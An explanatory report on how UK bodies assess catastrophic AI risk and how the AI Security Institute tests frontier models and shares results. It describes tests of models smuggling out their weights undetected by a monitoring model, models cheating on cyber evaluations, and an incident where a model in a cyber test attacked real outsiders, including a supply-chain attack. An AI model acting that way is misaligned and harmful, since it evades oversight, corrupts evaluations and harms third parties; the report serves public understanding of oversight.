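# Which government bodies assess catastrophic AI risk, and how AI safety institutes inform them

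## What a national risk assessment is and who in government contributes to it

A national risk assessment is a government's regular, structured comparison of the emergencies the country could face, by likelihood and impact. It rates floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and power cuts on the same scales, so that ministers can compare a danger the health department knows well with one that only the energy department understands. Since 2023, several governments have had to work out where advanced artificial intelligence (AI) belongs in this assessment, and have founded AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Most of the people who test the models do not write the national risk assessment, and neither group necessarily has the power to act on its findings.

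*National Risk Assessments*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), dates all-hazards national risk assessments to the early 2000s, when European governments were widening their idea of security from military defence to civil protection. The governments wanted one way to coordinate policing, disaster management, industrial safety and private security. Most of these assessments still leave out military risks. The OECD's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* uses the term "critical risk" for the combination of an event's likelihood and its potential for consequences of national significance. Among countries that follow its 2014 recommendation on critical risks, the OECD found that the number with a national risk assessment had risen significantly since 2016.

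### From scenario to plan

The British national risk assessment is the easiest to follow because the government publishes much of it. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public edition of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials start by writing a "reasonable worst case" scenario, which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, the scenario is an unknown pathogen that causes illness in up to half the population.

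They then estimate how likely the scenario is over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or over the next two years for deliberate attacks, because malicious threats change faster. They also judge its impact on human welfare, essential services, the economy, security and several other areas. The pandemic scenario received a likelihood of 5–25% and the highest possible impact score. Panels of experts from universities, industry, charities and local bodies challenge the results.

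The UK Government's Resilience Action Plan (2025) commits a lead department to plan for each risk in the assessment. The energy department leads planning for a national power cut, for example, while the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government, coordinates the other departments. Local emergency planners also receive the assessment and work out what it means for their area. Since nobody can predict exactly how an emergency will unfold, some of the planning covers consequences that many risks share, such as a loss of essential services.

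New evidence can change a risk's rating even when the danger itself has not changed. In the 2026 edition, officials raised the loss of drinking water to the top impact level because further analysis had shown much larger effects on essential services than they had expected. Ratings therefore depend heavily on the evidence that reaches the assessors, and evidence about AI is technical and goes out of date within months.

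AI also fits the format badly because the spread of a general-purpose technology, unlike a flood, has no clear start date. The UK Government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-running challenge that wears down resilience, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Officials study chronic risks by a separate method, and the owners of sudden risks must show how AI makes those risks worse. For example, AI can automate a cyber attack, speed it up and lower the skill it requires.

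### What officials mean by "catastrophic"

"Catastrophic" has no single official meaning. In British usage, a catastrophic risk is one with an impact score of 5 out of 5, which implies things like large numbers of casualties and high economic costs. The score does not depend on likelihood, so a national power cut counts as both catastrophic and unlikely.

The US Congress set a much higher threshold. The US Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) defines "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. It uses a separate term, "existential risk", for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Congress's examples of threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies, a category broad enough to include AI.

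California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk specifically for AI. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

These events differ greatly in size. An AI-assisted attack that seriously injured 60 people could meet California's threshold without coming close to setting back civilisation. The British scale stops at 5, so a long national power cut and something a thousand times worse would get the same score. That matters most for loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding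 paper, noted that some experts feared "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences" from this. Officials built the British scale for emergencies with a recovery phase, so permanent harm is hard to express on it.

### Evidence, assessment, ownership and power

People confuse four things when they discuss AI risk: producing evidence, assessing a risk, being responsible for managing it, and having the power to act on it. A recent test illustrates the differences.

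In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed AI models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, whereas the developer of a closed model can restrict or withdraw it. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This comparison is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do but doesn't estimate what is likely to happen in the world. If the gap holds, hacking skills that first appear in a closed model will be available within about half a year in open models, which no company can withdraw once people have downloaded them.

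That evidence alone doesn't establish how likely a national emergency is. To turn it into an assessment, someone has to judge who would use such a model, which systems they would attack, how well the defenders have prepared and how many people would lose power or water. Ian Hogarth, then chair of the AI Security Institute, made the general point in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that many risks come from deploying a model in a given context and are not inherent in the model.

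The UK Government acknowledged from the start that evaluations might not find the full extent of a model's capabilities, and listed evaluators' tendency to underestimate them among its research problems. Passing a capability test is therefore stronger evidence than failing one, since a model may fail only because the testers did not draw out its full ability.

Owning a risk means being accountable for the judgement about it and for the preparations. Owners often do much of the assessing themselves, which is one reason people confuse the two tasks. In an update on its response to the COVID-19 Inquiry, the UK Government argued that departments should own even the most serious risks because they have the expertise and the relationships with their sectors, and because a second set of planners at the centre of government would make it less clear who was in charge. This argument works well for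 electricity, where one department deals with one industry. It is weaker for AI, which could contribute to a cyber attack, a biological attack or a failure of several services at once, each with a different owner.

Separately, a government body may have power to act, which can mean legal authority over a developer, money, or the authority to make hospitals and water companies prepare. Ministers gave the British institute no legal authority over developers. According to its founding paper, the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any AI system as "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

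There is decent evidence that governments struggle to turn risk assessments into action, and not only with AI. *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, an OECD study of Ireland, Israel, Korea and the United States, found that officials in all four countries had trouble turning a risk they had identified into a plan that somebody carried out. One US official told interviewers that leaders may resist taking responsibility for a risk if no resources come with it. Four countries and a handful of interviews would not prove much alone, but the OECD's wider surveys support the finding. COVID-19 showed that governments had assessed risks without making the large investments, such as in stockpiles, that the assessments implied. The OECD also reported that most of the countries that responded have no public body responsible for ensuring accountability for the management of critical risks. Where such bodies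 exist, they can generally advise or warn but not punish.

### Four kinds of body

The resilience unit runs the national risk assessment and compares the risks. Its staff can see all the risks together, including how one can lead to another, such as a power cut that stops the water supply and then the phones. They are generalists and depend on other people for detailed knowledge of any one hazard. In Britain the unit sits in the Cabinet Office and answers to ministers there. Ireland splits the job between the prime minister's department and the Department of Defence, which the OECD thinks may produce overlaps or gaps.

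A technology ministry makes AI policy and may keep an inventory of AI risks. Britain's technology ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to maintain a register of individual AI risks to national security, the economy and society. Officials in such a ministry know the industry, the regulators and the current law better than anyone else in government. They answer to the technology secretary, who answers to Parliament. They are also responsible for encouraging the country to invest in AI and use it, which is a good reason for someone outside the ministry to read the register, even though it doesn't prove bias.

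Intelligence agencies, which study people more than technology, produce threat assessments of what hostile states, criminals and terrorists intend to do and are able to do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, judged that ransomware "almost certainly represents the most likely disruptive threat" to the civil nuclear sector, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Intercepted messages might reveal whether a particular group is planning an attack, which model testing cannot do. The centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which answers to the Foreign Secretary and is overseen largely in private by a committee of parliamentarians. Outsiders rarely see the reasoning behind intelligence assessments, but in October 2023 the Prime Minister published an analysis of AI risks that included an assessment by the intelligence community, a step that Hogarth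 called unusual.

The AI safety institute can test AI models, sometimes before their public release if the developer agrees to give it pre-deployment access. Universities and private firms also test models, but the UK Government argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, testers have to know the right answer to judge a model's advice on a weapon. The institute therefore needs close ties to the intelligence agencies, and in 2024 its advisory board included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. It has more than 100 technical staff and is a directorate of DSIT, so it answers to the same minister as the officials who write AI policy.

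### How the institutes began

The first institute grew out of the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (April 2023) presented the taskforce as a way to accelerate the country's own capability in the technology behind systems like ChatGPT. Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June and reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. By his account, DSIT had one AI researcher when he arrived. By September the emphasis had shifted to risk, and ministers renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. They told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

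On 2 November 2023, at the end of a two-day international summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (UK Government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on AI safety at the summit, and eleven countries and the leading AI companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. The United States announced its own institute the same month. Five more jurisdictions followed within a year, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). The paper groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

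A government that founds such a body still has to connect it to the rest of the state. Readers can judge how far it has done so by asking four questions. Who tests the models? Who assesses what the results mean for the likelihood and impact of a national emergency? Who owns the risk and must answer for the preparations? Who can act, either by making a developer change or delay a model or by preparing everyone else for it?

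## How the United Kingdom divides responsibility for AI risk

Until July 2026, two British ministries shared most of the work on AI risk. The Cabinet Office ran the national risk assessment, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept a separate register of AI risks and housed the AI Security Institute (AISI). Then a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office. A search of government publications did not show who now keeps the AI risk register. The latest list of lead departments it found is from 2023 and has no entry for AI.

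### Four records of AI risk

The most important record for emergency planning is the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the classified comparison of emergencies. The COBR Directorate, part of the Cabinet Office, is responsible for it. The government formed the directorate in 2025 by merging its long-term resilience staff with its crisis managers, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), from the Cabinet Office. Officials update the NSRA one risk at a time, and independently chaired panels of outside specialists review the updated entries.

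The method is under review, with changes due from 2027. One option is to write several scenarios for each risk instead of a single "reasonable worst case". That would probably help with AI, which could cause harm in very different ways.

Outsiders cannot check how AI appears in the NSRA, which is classified. They can read its public version, the National Risk Register (NRR), but the UK Government acknowledges that it does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas. A risk missing from the NRR may therefore still be in the NSRA.

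The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025*, published in August 2025, refers to AI as a chronic risk, as does the edition of 14 July 2026. In the 2026 edition's 95 entries (87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios), AI appears as something that can make other emergencies worse.

The UK Government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025), which was its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks. The analysis covers 26 risks under seven themes. The technology and cyber security theme includes a chapter of about four pages on AI, alongside chapters on cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies. The analysis is useful background for planners, but it is not an emergency plan.

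DSIT's AI risk register was the most specialised of the four. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate, the DSIT team that maintained it, the Central AI Risk Function, also worked with AISI to coordinate efforts to make AI harms, including harm from loss of control, less likely and less severe.

### Where loss of control appears

In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February in a written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said that the existing register referred to AI as a chronic risk, that the Chronic Risks Analysis also covered it, and that DSIT's AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios, but he did not say whether the next National Risk Register would include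 them.

The next edition came out less than five months later. Defence Online (2026), a trade publication, counted seven new risks. Those the government described include cyber attacks on water and data infrastructure, a "digital resilience failure" like the global IT outage of July 2024, and interference in the democratic process. None of these is a loss-of-control scenario. The Cabinet Office discussed AI in its progress report on resilience, published the same day, mainly as a danger to the economy, jobs and social trust, and singled out deepfakes that spread false news.

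A risk in the NSRA gets a worst-case scenario, a review by outside experts and a lead department that has to plan for it. The government also checks its 23 response capabilities against worst-case planning assumptions, and in 2026 it set up a team to challenge the results. Jarvis described no comparable process for the scenarios in DSIT's register. He gave Parliament only two sentences about the register, so it is unclear whether anyone used those scenarios for planning.

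There is a reasonable case for leaving loss of control out of an emergency register. Planners need some estimate of likelihood, and the House of Lords Library reported that experts disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. The register already includes a pandemic caused by an unidentified pathogen, so planners can evidently work with an unknown cause, but past pandemics give them some idea of how often to expect another.

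Since the Library's briefing, there has also been new evidence of AI agents taking consequential actions that their operators had not intended. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described several such incidents over the summer and said that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had all reported them. These incidents make it harder to treat AI risk as a subject for long-term analysis only, though they don't show that a national emergency is likely.

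### The lead department rule

In the United Kingdom, the department that deals with a subject day to day also leads on emergencies in it, so there is no single ministry for emergencies. This is called the lead government department rule, and the Cabinet Office decides which department leads. The lead department's duties include watching for new risks, assessing scenarios, prevention, preparation, response and recovery, according to the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023).

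The lead department can change from one stage of an emergency to the next. For floods in England, the environment department leads the response and the housing department leads the recovery. A lead department is also supposed to identify the other departments it needs and coordinate them. Its most senior civil servant answers to the secretary of state, who answers to Parliament, so in principle a named politician is always accountable.

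The government updated its list of lead departments on 18 August 2023, and a search found no later edition. The list covers 46 types of emergency, none of which is specific to AI. Most entries describe what has gone wrong rather than which technology caused it, so they can still cover emergencies caused by AI. The table applies the list to some hypothetical AI-related emergencies in England.

| Hypothetical emergency | Matching entry in the 2023 list | Lead department for assessing the risk |
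|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyber attack causes a power cut | Disruption of electricity, gas and fuel services | Energy Security and Net Zero |
| AI-assisted cyber attack cuts off drinking water | Disruption of water supply | Environment, Food and Rural Affairs |
| AI-assisted cyber attack disables phone networks | Disruption of telecommunication services | DSIT (since abolished) |
| Terrorists use AI advice to release a pathogen | Release following a malicious attack | Home Office, or the environment department if the target is the water supply |
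| Faulty AI systems disrupt banking | Disruption of financial services | Treasury |
| AI-generated material disrupts an election | Threats to electoral processes | Cabinet Office and the housing department |
| AI agents act outside human oversight and people cannot stop them | None | None named |

The list is weakest on loss of control. If runaway AI agents caused a power cut, the energy department would lead the response. But no department on the list is responsible for estimating how likely such agents are, or for working out how to stop them before they reach the power grid. Energy officials would have little reason to develop that expertise, since runaway agents are only one of many possible causes of power cuts.

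The government left a small number of risk types off the list on national security grounds, and AI could be one of them. The list also predates AISI and DSIT's Central AI Risk Function, so the original omission of AI is unsurprising. The apparent lack of a new edition in more than three years is harder to excuse, given how much has happened in AI since. At least three of the departments on the list have also been abolished or renamed.

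If an emergency occurs and it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on the choice and coordinates the response until a lead is in place. This arrangement would cover an AI crisis, but it applies only once an emergency has begun, and much of a lead department's work comes in the years before.

The National Security Council, a Cabinet committee that the Prime Minister chairs, sits above the departments. Since July 2024 it has had a separate ministerial committee for resilience. For the most serious risks, the Cabinet Office sometimes co-chairs a risk board with the lead department, and the board can pass problems up to the resilience committee, according to the UK Government.

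Parliament sees little of this. In January 2026 Darren Jones, who then chaired the resilience committee, confirmed to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that departments report back to the National Security Council, which meets roughly once a month and keeps its minutes private (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The joint committee's chair, Matt Western, had hoped that DSIT would attend and asked how central the department would be to national security. Jones replied that it was important and gave AISI's work as one example, but he did not name a specific AI risk for which DSIT was answerable.

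### What DSIT told Parliament

In December 2025 an MP asked DSIT who its chief risk officer was for national security risks. Narayan (2025), then a junior minister at DSIT, named no one in the reply, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. Narayan said that lead departments own the risks in the NSRA and that DSIT managed those related to its work through its ordinary processes. Senior leaders received regular reports on those risks, and the department's audit and risk committee then scrutinised them.

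Those processes mainly existed to keep a ministry running properly. In its accounting officer system statement, which sets out who answers for what, DSIT (2026) made the senior leadership team responsible for the main risks to the department and its objectives. Directors general, the second-highest rank of civil servant, were "ultimately accountable" for risk management.

Leaders could use that system to learn that a broadband project was running late, for example. Judging whether an AI model might help someone attack the country requires different skills. DSIT may well have had people with those skills, since AISI was in the department, but the answer did not identify who was accountable for the judgement.

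In February 2026 an MP asked how DSIT defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. In his reply on 5 March, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that many experts took the possibility seriously. He described AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow people's goals. He did not give a definition or say whether departments shared one.

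RAND Europe, a research organisation, studied loss-of-control emergencies for the UK government. In July 2025, it recommended that governments, developers and others agree on a clear, shared definition of loss of control, with criteria for detecting an incident.

The House of Lords Library, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, distinguished passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people stop supervising AI properly, perhaps because its decisions are too fast or complex to follow, or because they trust it too much. In the active form, AI systems themselves undermine human control. A department that considered only the active form could miss a hospital system that nobody understood any more, while one that considered both might count thousands of badly supervised chatbots.

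In the incidents of summer 2026, AI agents acted in ways their operators had not anticipated. A definition of loss of control based on unintended behaviour would include these incidents, but one that also required people to be unable to regain control might exclude most of them. Without an agreed threshold, two departments could disagree about whether to report the same incident as a loss of control.

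DSIT ministers avoided similar questions about assessment. Asked in the House of Lords whether the government had assessed the national security risks of superintelligent AI, Baroness Lloyd (2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) said that AISI's role was to build an evidence base on such risks. Asked what assessment DSIT had made of advanced AI risks across government, Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) pointed to AISI and the National Security Strategy. Neither minister mentioned the AI risk register, although Jarvis had told Parliament about it eight days before Narayan's answer.

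In these written answers, ministers repeatedly responded to questions about assessment by describing evidence-gathering. This doesn't prove that DSIT lacked a definition or an assessment, since written answers are usually short and cautious.

### The intelligence bodies

The intelligence agencies do some of the work of assessing AI threats. MI5, the domestic security service, has said publicly that it is thinking about loss of control. In October 2025 its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, spoke of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight". He stressed that he was not predicting the scenarios seen in films, and said people would expect MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking now about how to defend the country in the years ahead.

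McCallum's speech is weak evidence of who does what, but the government gave slightly more detail when a peer asked what it had made of his remarks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025) said that his department worked with the intelligence community, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre for AI, to assess threats and shape policy. The Home Office's role makes sense because it already leads on most counter-terrorism in Britain, but Hanson did not say who decides when these bodies disagree.

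The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, has the clearest public role. It advises organisations on cyber threats, including those that AI makes worse. It is working with the Cabinet Office on an index of how well essential services could withstand a cyber attack, with a pilot planned for 2026. On 16 July 2026 it wrote to the House of Commons Treasury Committee about frontier AI models (National Cyber Security Centre, 2026), so its advice reaches parliamentarians as well as ministers. In October it joined the Cabinet Office, AISI and the culture department in announcing new measures against AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

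Less is known about the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the Cabinet Office body that prepares intelligence assessments for senior ministers, than about the other bodies. It would be a natural place to combine AISI's test results with secret information about who wants to misuse AI. A search found nothing published about its work on AI, which is unsurprising for an intelligence body. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone regularly combines the two kinds of evidence.

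### DSIT's abolition in July 2026

DSIT published its accounting officer statement on 14 July 2026, the same day as the new National Risk Register. About a week later Burnham abolished the department. The UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, announced that responsibility for AI strategy, public sector AI adoption and AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department.

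The government reasoned that technology should not have its own ministry because it is part of every industry and public service. The Institute for Government, a think tank, disagreed. It called DSIT "a department that made sense" and a rare example of a well-thought-out reorganisation.

The Cabinet Office is better placed to make other departments act on AI risk, but the reorganisation separated AI policy from closely related subjects such as cyber security. The Cabinet Office had passed responsibility for cyber security to DSIT's Government Digital Service in June 2025. If that service still holds it, it is now in the culture department, its third department in about 14 months.

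Narayan, the minister who had answered for DSIT on loss of control, is now the senior minister for AI and attends Cabinet meetings. Privacy Laws & Business reported in *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* that he would work from the Cabinet Office, and he signed a letter to a Commons committee from there on 23 September (Narayan, 2026). He also has a post in the business department. MPs can put the same questions about loss of control to him in his new role.

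#### The AI Taskforce

Burnham also created an AI Taskforce to direct the government's AI strategy. It sits in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines the Prime Minister's staff with the core of the Cabinet Office. Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ollie Ilott, a director general, runs the taskforce day to day. Civil Service World reported his appointment in *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

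The taskforce has a lot of access to power, but its published remit is mainly about growth and better public services. In the July announcement, Narayan mentioned securing the country between reindustrialising with AI and supporting public services. By October he was putting more emphasis on security. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that the Prime Minister had given him a seat at the Cabinet table because the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe. The summer's incidents may explain the change, although a minister speaking about security would naturally stress it.

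At least one person, Jade Leung, works with both the taskforce and AISI. In September 2026 she became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce. For personal reasons, she left her jobs as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI at the end of that month. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". Someone with roles in both bodies can take findings to ministers quickly, but the arrangement depends on who holds the job.

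#### Who holds AISI and the AI risk register

AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to both the fact sheet and the taskforce announcement. The announcement places it more precisely in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. AISI's website still listed DSIT as its parent department in December 2026, but the page appears to have been out of date, since DSIT no longer existed.

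The move was easy because AISI had been part of DSIT. AISI does not appear in DSIT's July 2026 list of arm's-length bodies, which are more independent and often have their own boards. In January 2025, the government said it intended to give the institute a basis in law, which would have made it harder to reorganise.

Neither the AI risk register nor the Central AI Risk Function appears in the fact sheet, and a search found no later document that names a new body responsible for the register. The Cabinet Office is the most likely one because it took over AI strategy. It could also be the business department, and individual entries may have moved elsewhere with the subjects they cover.

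MPs also had trouble following the changes. Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had written to three secretaries of state to ask where DSIT's teams would go. A month later the committee wrote to Narayan about AI safety, in a letter addressed to him at both his departments (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The business committee wrote to him about AI regulation within a fortnight. Either committee could ask who keeps the register and whether it still includes loss of control.

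If the register of AI risks did move to the Cabinet Office, that office now keeps it, runs the national risk assessment, makes AI policy and houses the people who test the models. That should make it easier for test results to reach the people who rate national emergencies. It would also make the Cabinet Office the obvious lead department for loss of control, since the lead is usually the department with the main policy responsibility.

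The government has resisted central ownership of other risks, arguing that departments have the expertise. Much of the expertise on AI has just moved to the centre of government, so the same argument now supports making the Cabinet Office the lead. The disadvantage is that the Cabinet Office would choose itself as lead and then check its own work, with outside expert panels as the main safeguard.

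## What the UK AI Security Institute tests and who receives the results

The AI Security Institute (AISI) shares its test results with developers, other parts of the British state and allied governments, and publishes some of the results. Developers take part voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them.

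### Staff, money and research areas

In mid-2026, AISI had an annual budget of £66 million and priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Its technical staff include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Some of its policy and operations staff came from the Prime Minister's office or the national security community. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) noted in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has hired good people despite paying less than private companies.

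AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) lists six kinds of risk that its teams study: hacking, the misuse of chemistry and biology, other crime, AI systems that act without proper oversight, manipulation of people, and the effects of widespread AI use on society. AISI prioritises severe and widespread harms, threats to national security, and problems that a government body is best placed to work on. It left its chemistry and biology methods out of the agenda, presumably because the details could help an attacker.

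The teams first work out what could go wrong. For loss of control, they use methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. AISI then lists the skills a model would need to cause the failure and tests them separately. To copy itself across the internet, for example, an AI system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), get hold of computers, install itself on them and stay there. One test measures whether a model can smuggle out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI model detecting it.

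The test for criminal misuse is simpler. AISI and other government bodies wrote questions that a criminal might ask, such as how to embezzle money without the auditors noticing. AISI asked various models these questions and used another model to classify each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. In 2025 the tests covered only single questions in text, so they did not measure how much help a criminal could get from follow-up questions or voice cloning.

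### How AISI gets the models

AISI has no legal authority over developers, so it relies on agreements to get access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give it that authority. The government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by Adam Beaumont (2025), AISI's director at the time. AISI also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, with Microsoft.

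Developers usually let AISI send questions and tasks to models running on the company's own servers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public summary of its test results, some of these models are unreleased and some have different safeguards from the public version. Testers want a version with fewer safeguards because a refusal can hide whether the model could have answered.

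With this kind of access, AISI often cannot fine-tune models (train them further on a particular task). An attacker with an open-weight model could do that, so AISI warns that it may underestimate what models can do at their best. Anyone can download open-weight models, so AISI can test them without the developer's permission.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In spring 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. People disagreed about how dangerous it was. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the computer scientist Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Governments wanted an independent assessment of the model's abilities, and PoliticsHome reported that AISI published the only one. It also reported that Britain and the United States were the only governments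 known to have direct access to the model.

AISI has described its general method and published the main results for Mythos Preview, which together give most of the sequence.

AISI's cyber team works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research to identify how AI-assisted hacking could cause serious harm. The team defines the skills a model would need in each scenario and builds tests for them. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated cyber tests. AISI keeps some of its methods secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the scenarios match those in the national risk assessment.

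**Access.** Anthropic gave AISI early access to the model. Neither the contract terms nor the length of the testing period appears to be public.

AISI's automated tests include capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. For its Trends Report, AISI normally ran each task ten times, because a model may fail once and succeed the next time. In 2026, AISI found that models solved harder tasks when testers raised the usual limits on computing power.

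**Simulated attacks.** AISI also tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out long, multi-step attacks on practice networks. The model continued the trend of improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and did significantly better than its predecessors in the simulated attacks. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations.

AISI usually has cyber and AI specialists work with a model by hand to find its limits and see how little help it needs. Staff also have to read the records of what the model did, because a high score can be misleading. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

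AISI tells developers about worrying abilities and weak safeguards, and it briefs policymakers. It published a blog post on Mythos Preview, but its reports on the model to Anthropic and the government are not public, and neither is any list of the officials who received them. Anthropic did not need AISI's consent to release the model.

### When a test affected outsiders

On 4 August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people and organisations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had asked it to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, and AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, as was its standard practice at the time.

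In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected outsiders. In at least one, it pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that other organisations rely on. AISI no longer enables internet access by default. On 1 October it described further security changes and said that work remained. AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October.

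The incident probably influenced Anthropic's own risk rating. In the *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said the change reflected greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's disclosure was presumably one of them.

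### Who receives the results

AISI calls informing governments "state awareness", which it describes as sharing findings with the main decision-makers so that they understand the technology and can design policy to fit it. AISI focuses on the rest of the British government, the US government and national security partners. It also tries to influence companies, directly by working with them on safety and indirectly by helping to write international standards.

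| Recipient | What AISI provides | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Worrying abilities, ways around safeguards, advice on fixes | Most of the reports, and which fixes followed |
| Ministers and No 10 | Research findings and advice | What the briefings contain and how often they happen |
| Security agencies | Joint work on cyber threats, briefings, crisis exercises | Which test results they receive |
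| Home Office and police | Scenarios for AI-assisted crime, test results | How the results have changed police priorities |
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | Joint work on threats | Which results it receives |
| Foreign governments | Joint tests, shared methods and findings | Findings that the partners keep private |
| The public | Blog posts, papers, free testing software, the Trends Report | Details of high-risk tests and most model-by-model results |

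Developers can act on the results fastest, since they can fix a safeguard before a model goes on sale. In 2025, working with OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI found dozens of weaknesses in the companies' protections against biological misuse, according to Beaumont. In 2026 AISI also attacked the systems that AI companies use internally to monitor their own models. AISI's findings are not binding, the business magazine Raconteur noted.

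Beaumont wrote that AISI ran several exercises and briefings in 2025, with national security partners and across government, to help teams plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. Within government, the exercises may be more useful than the test scores. Few officials know what to do with a capture-the-flag result, but an exercise can make them decide who should contact whom if a new model suddenly made hacking much easier. Beaumont did not name the departments that took part or describe what they learned.

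The Prime Minister lost an unusually direct source of AISI's findings when Jade Leung stepped down as his adviser in September 2026. On 30 November, AISI published a letter to him from its current directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), so they can evidently address him without going through a minister.

AISI says it also gains insight into existing threats from its work with Dstl, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community. The Home Office and police help write the crime scenarios, and AISI hopes its results will help police decide where to put their resources.

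### The Frontier AI Trends Report

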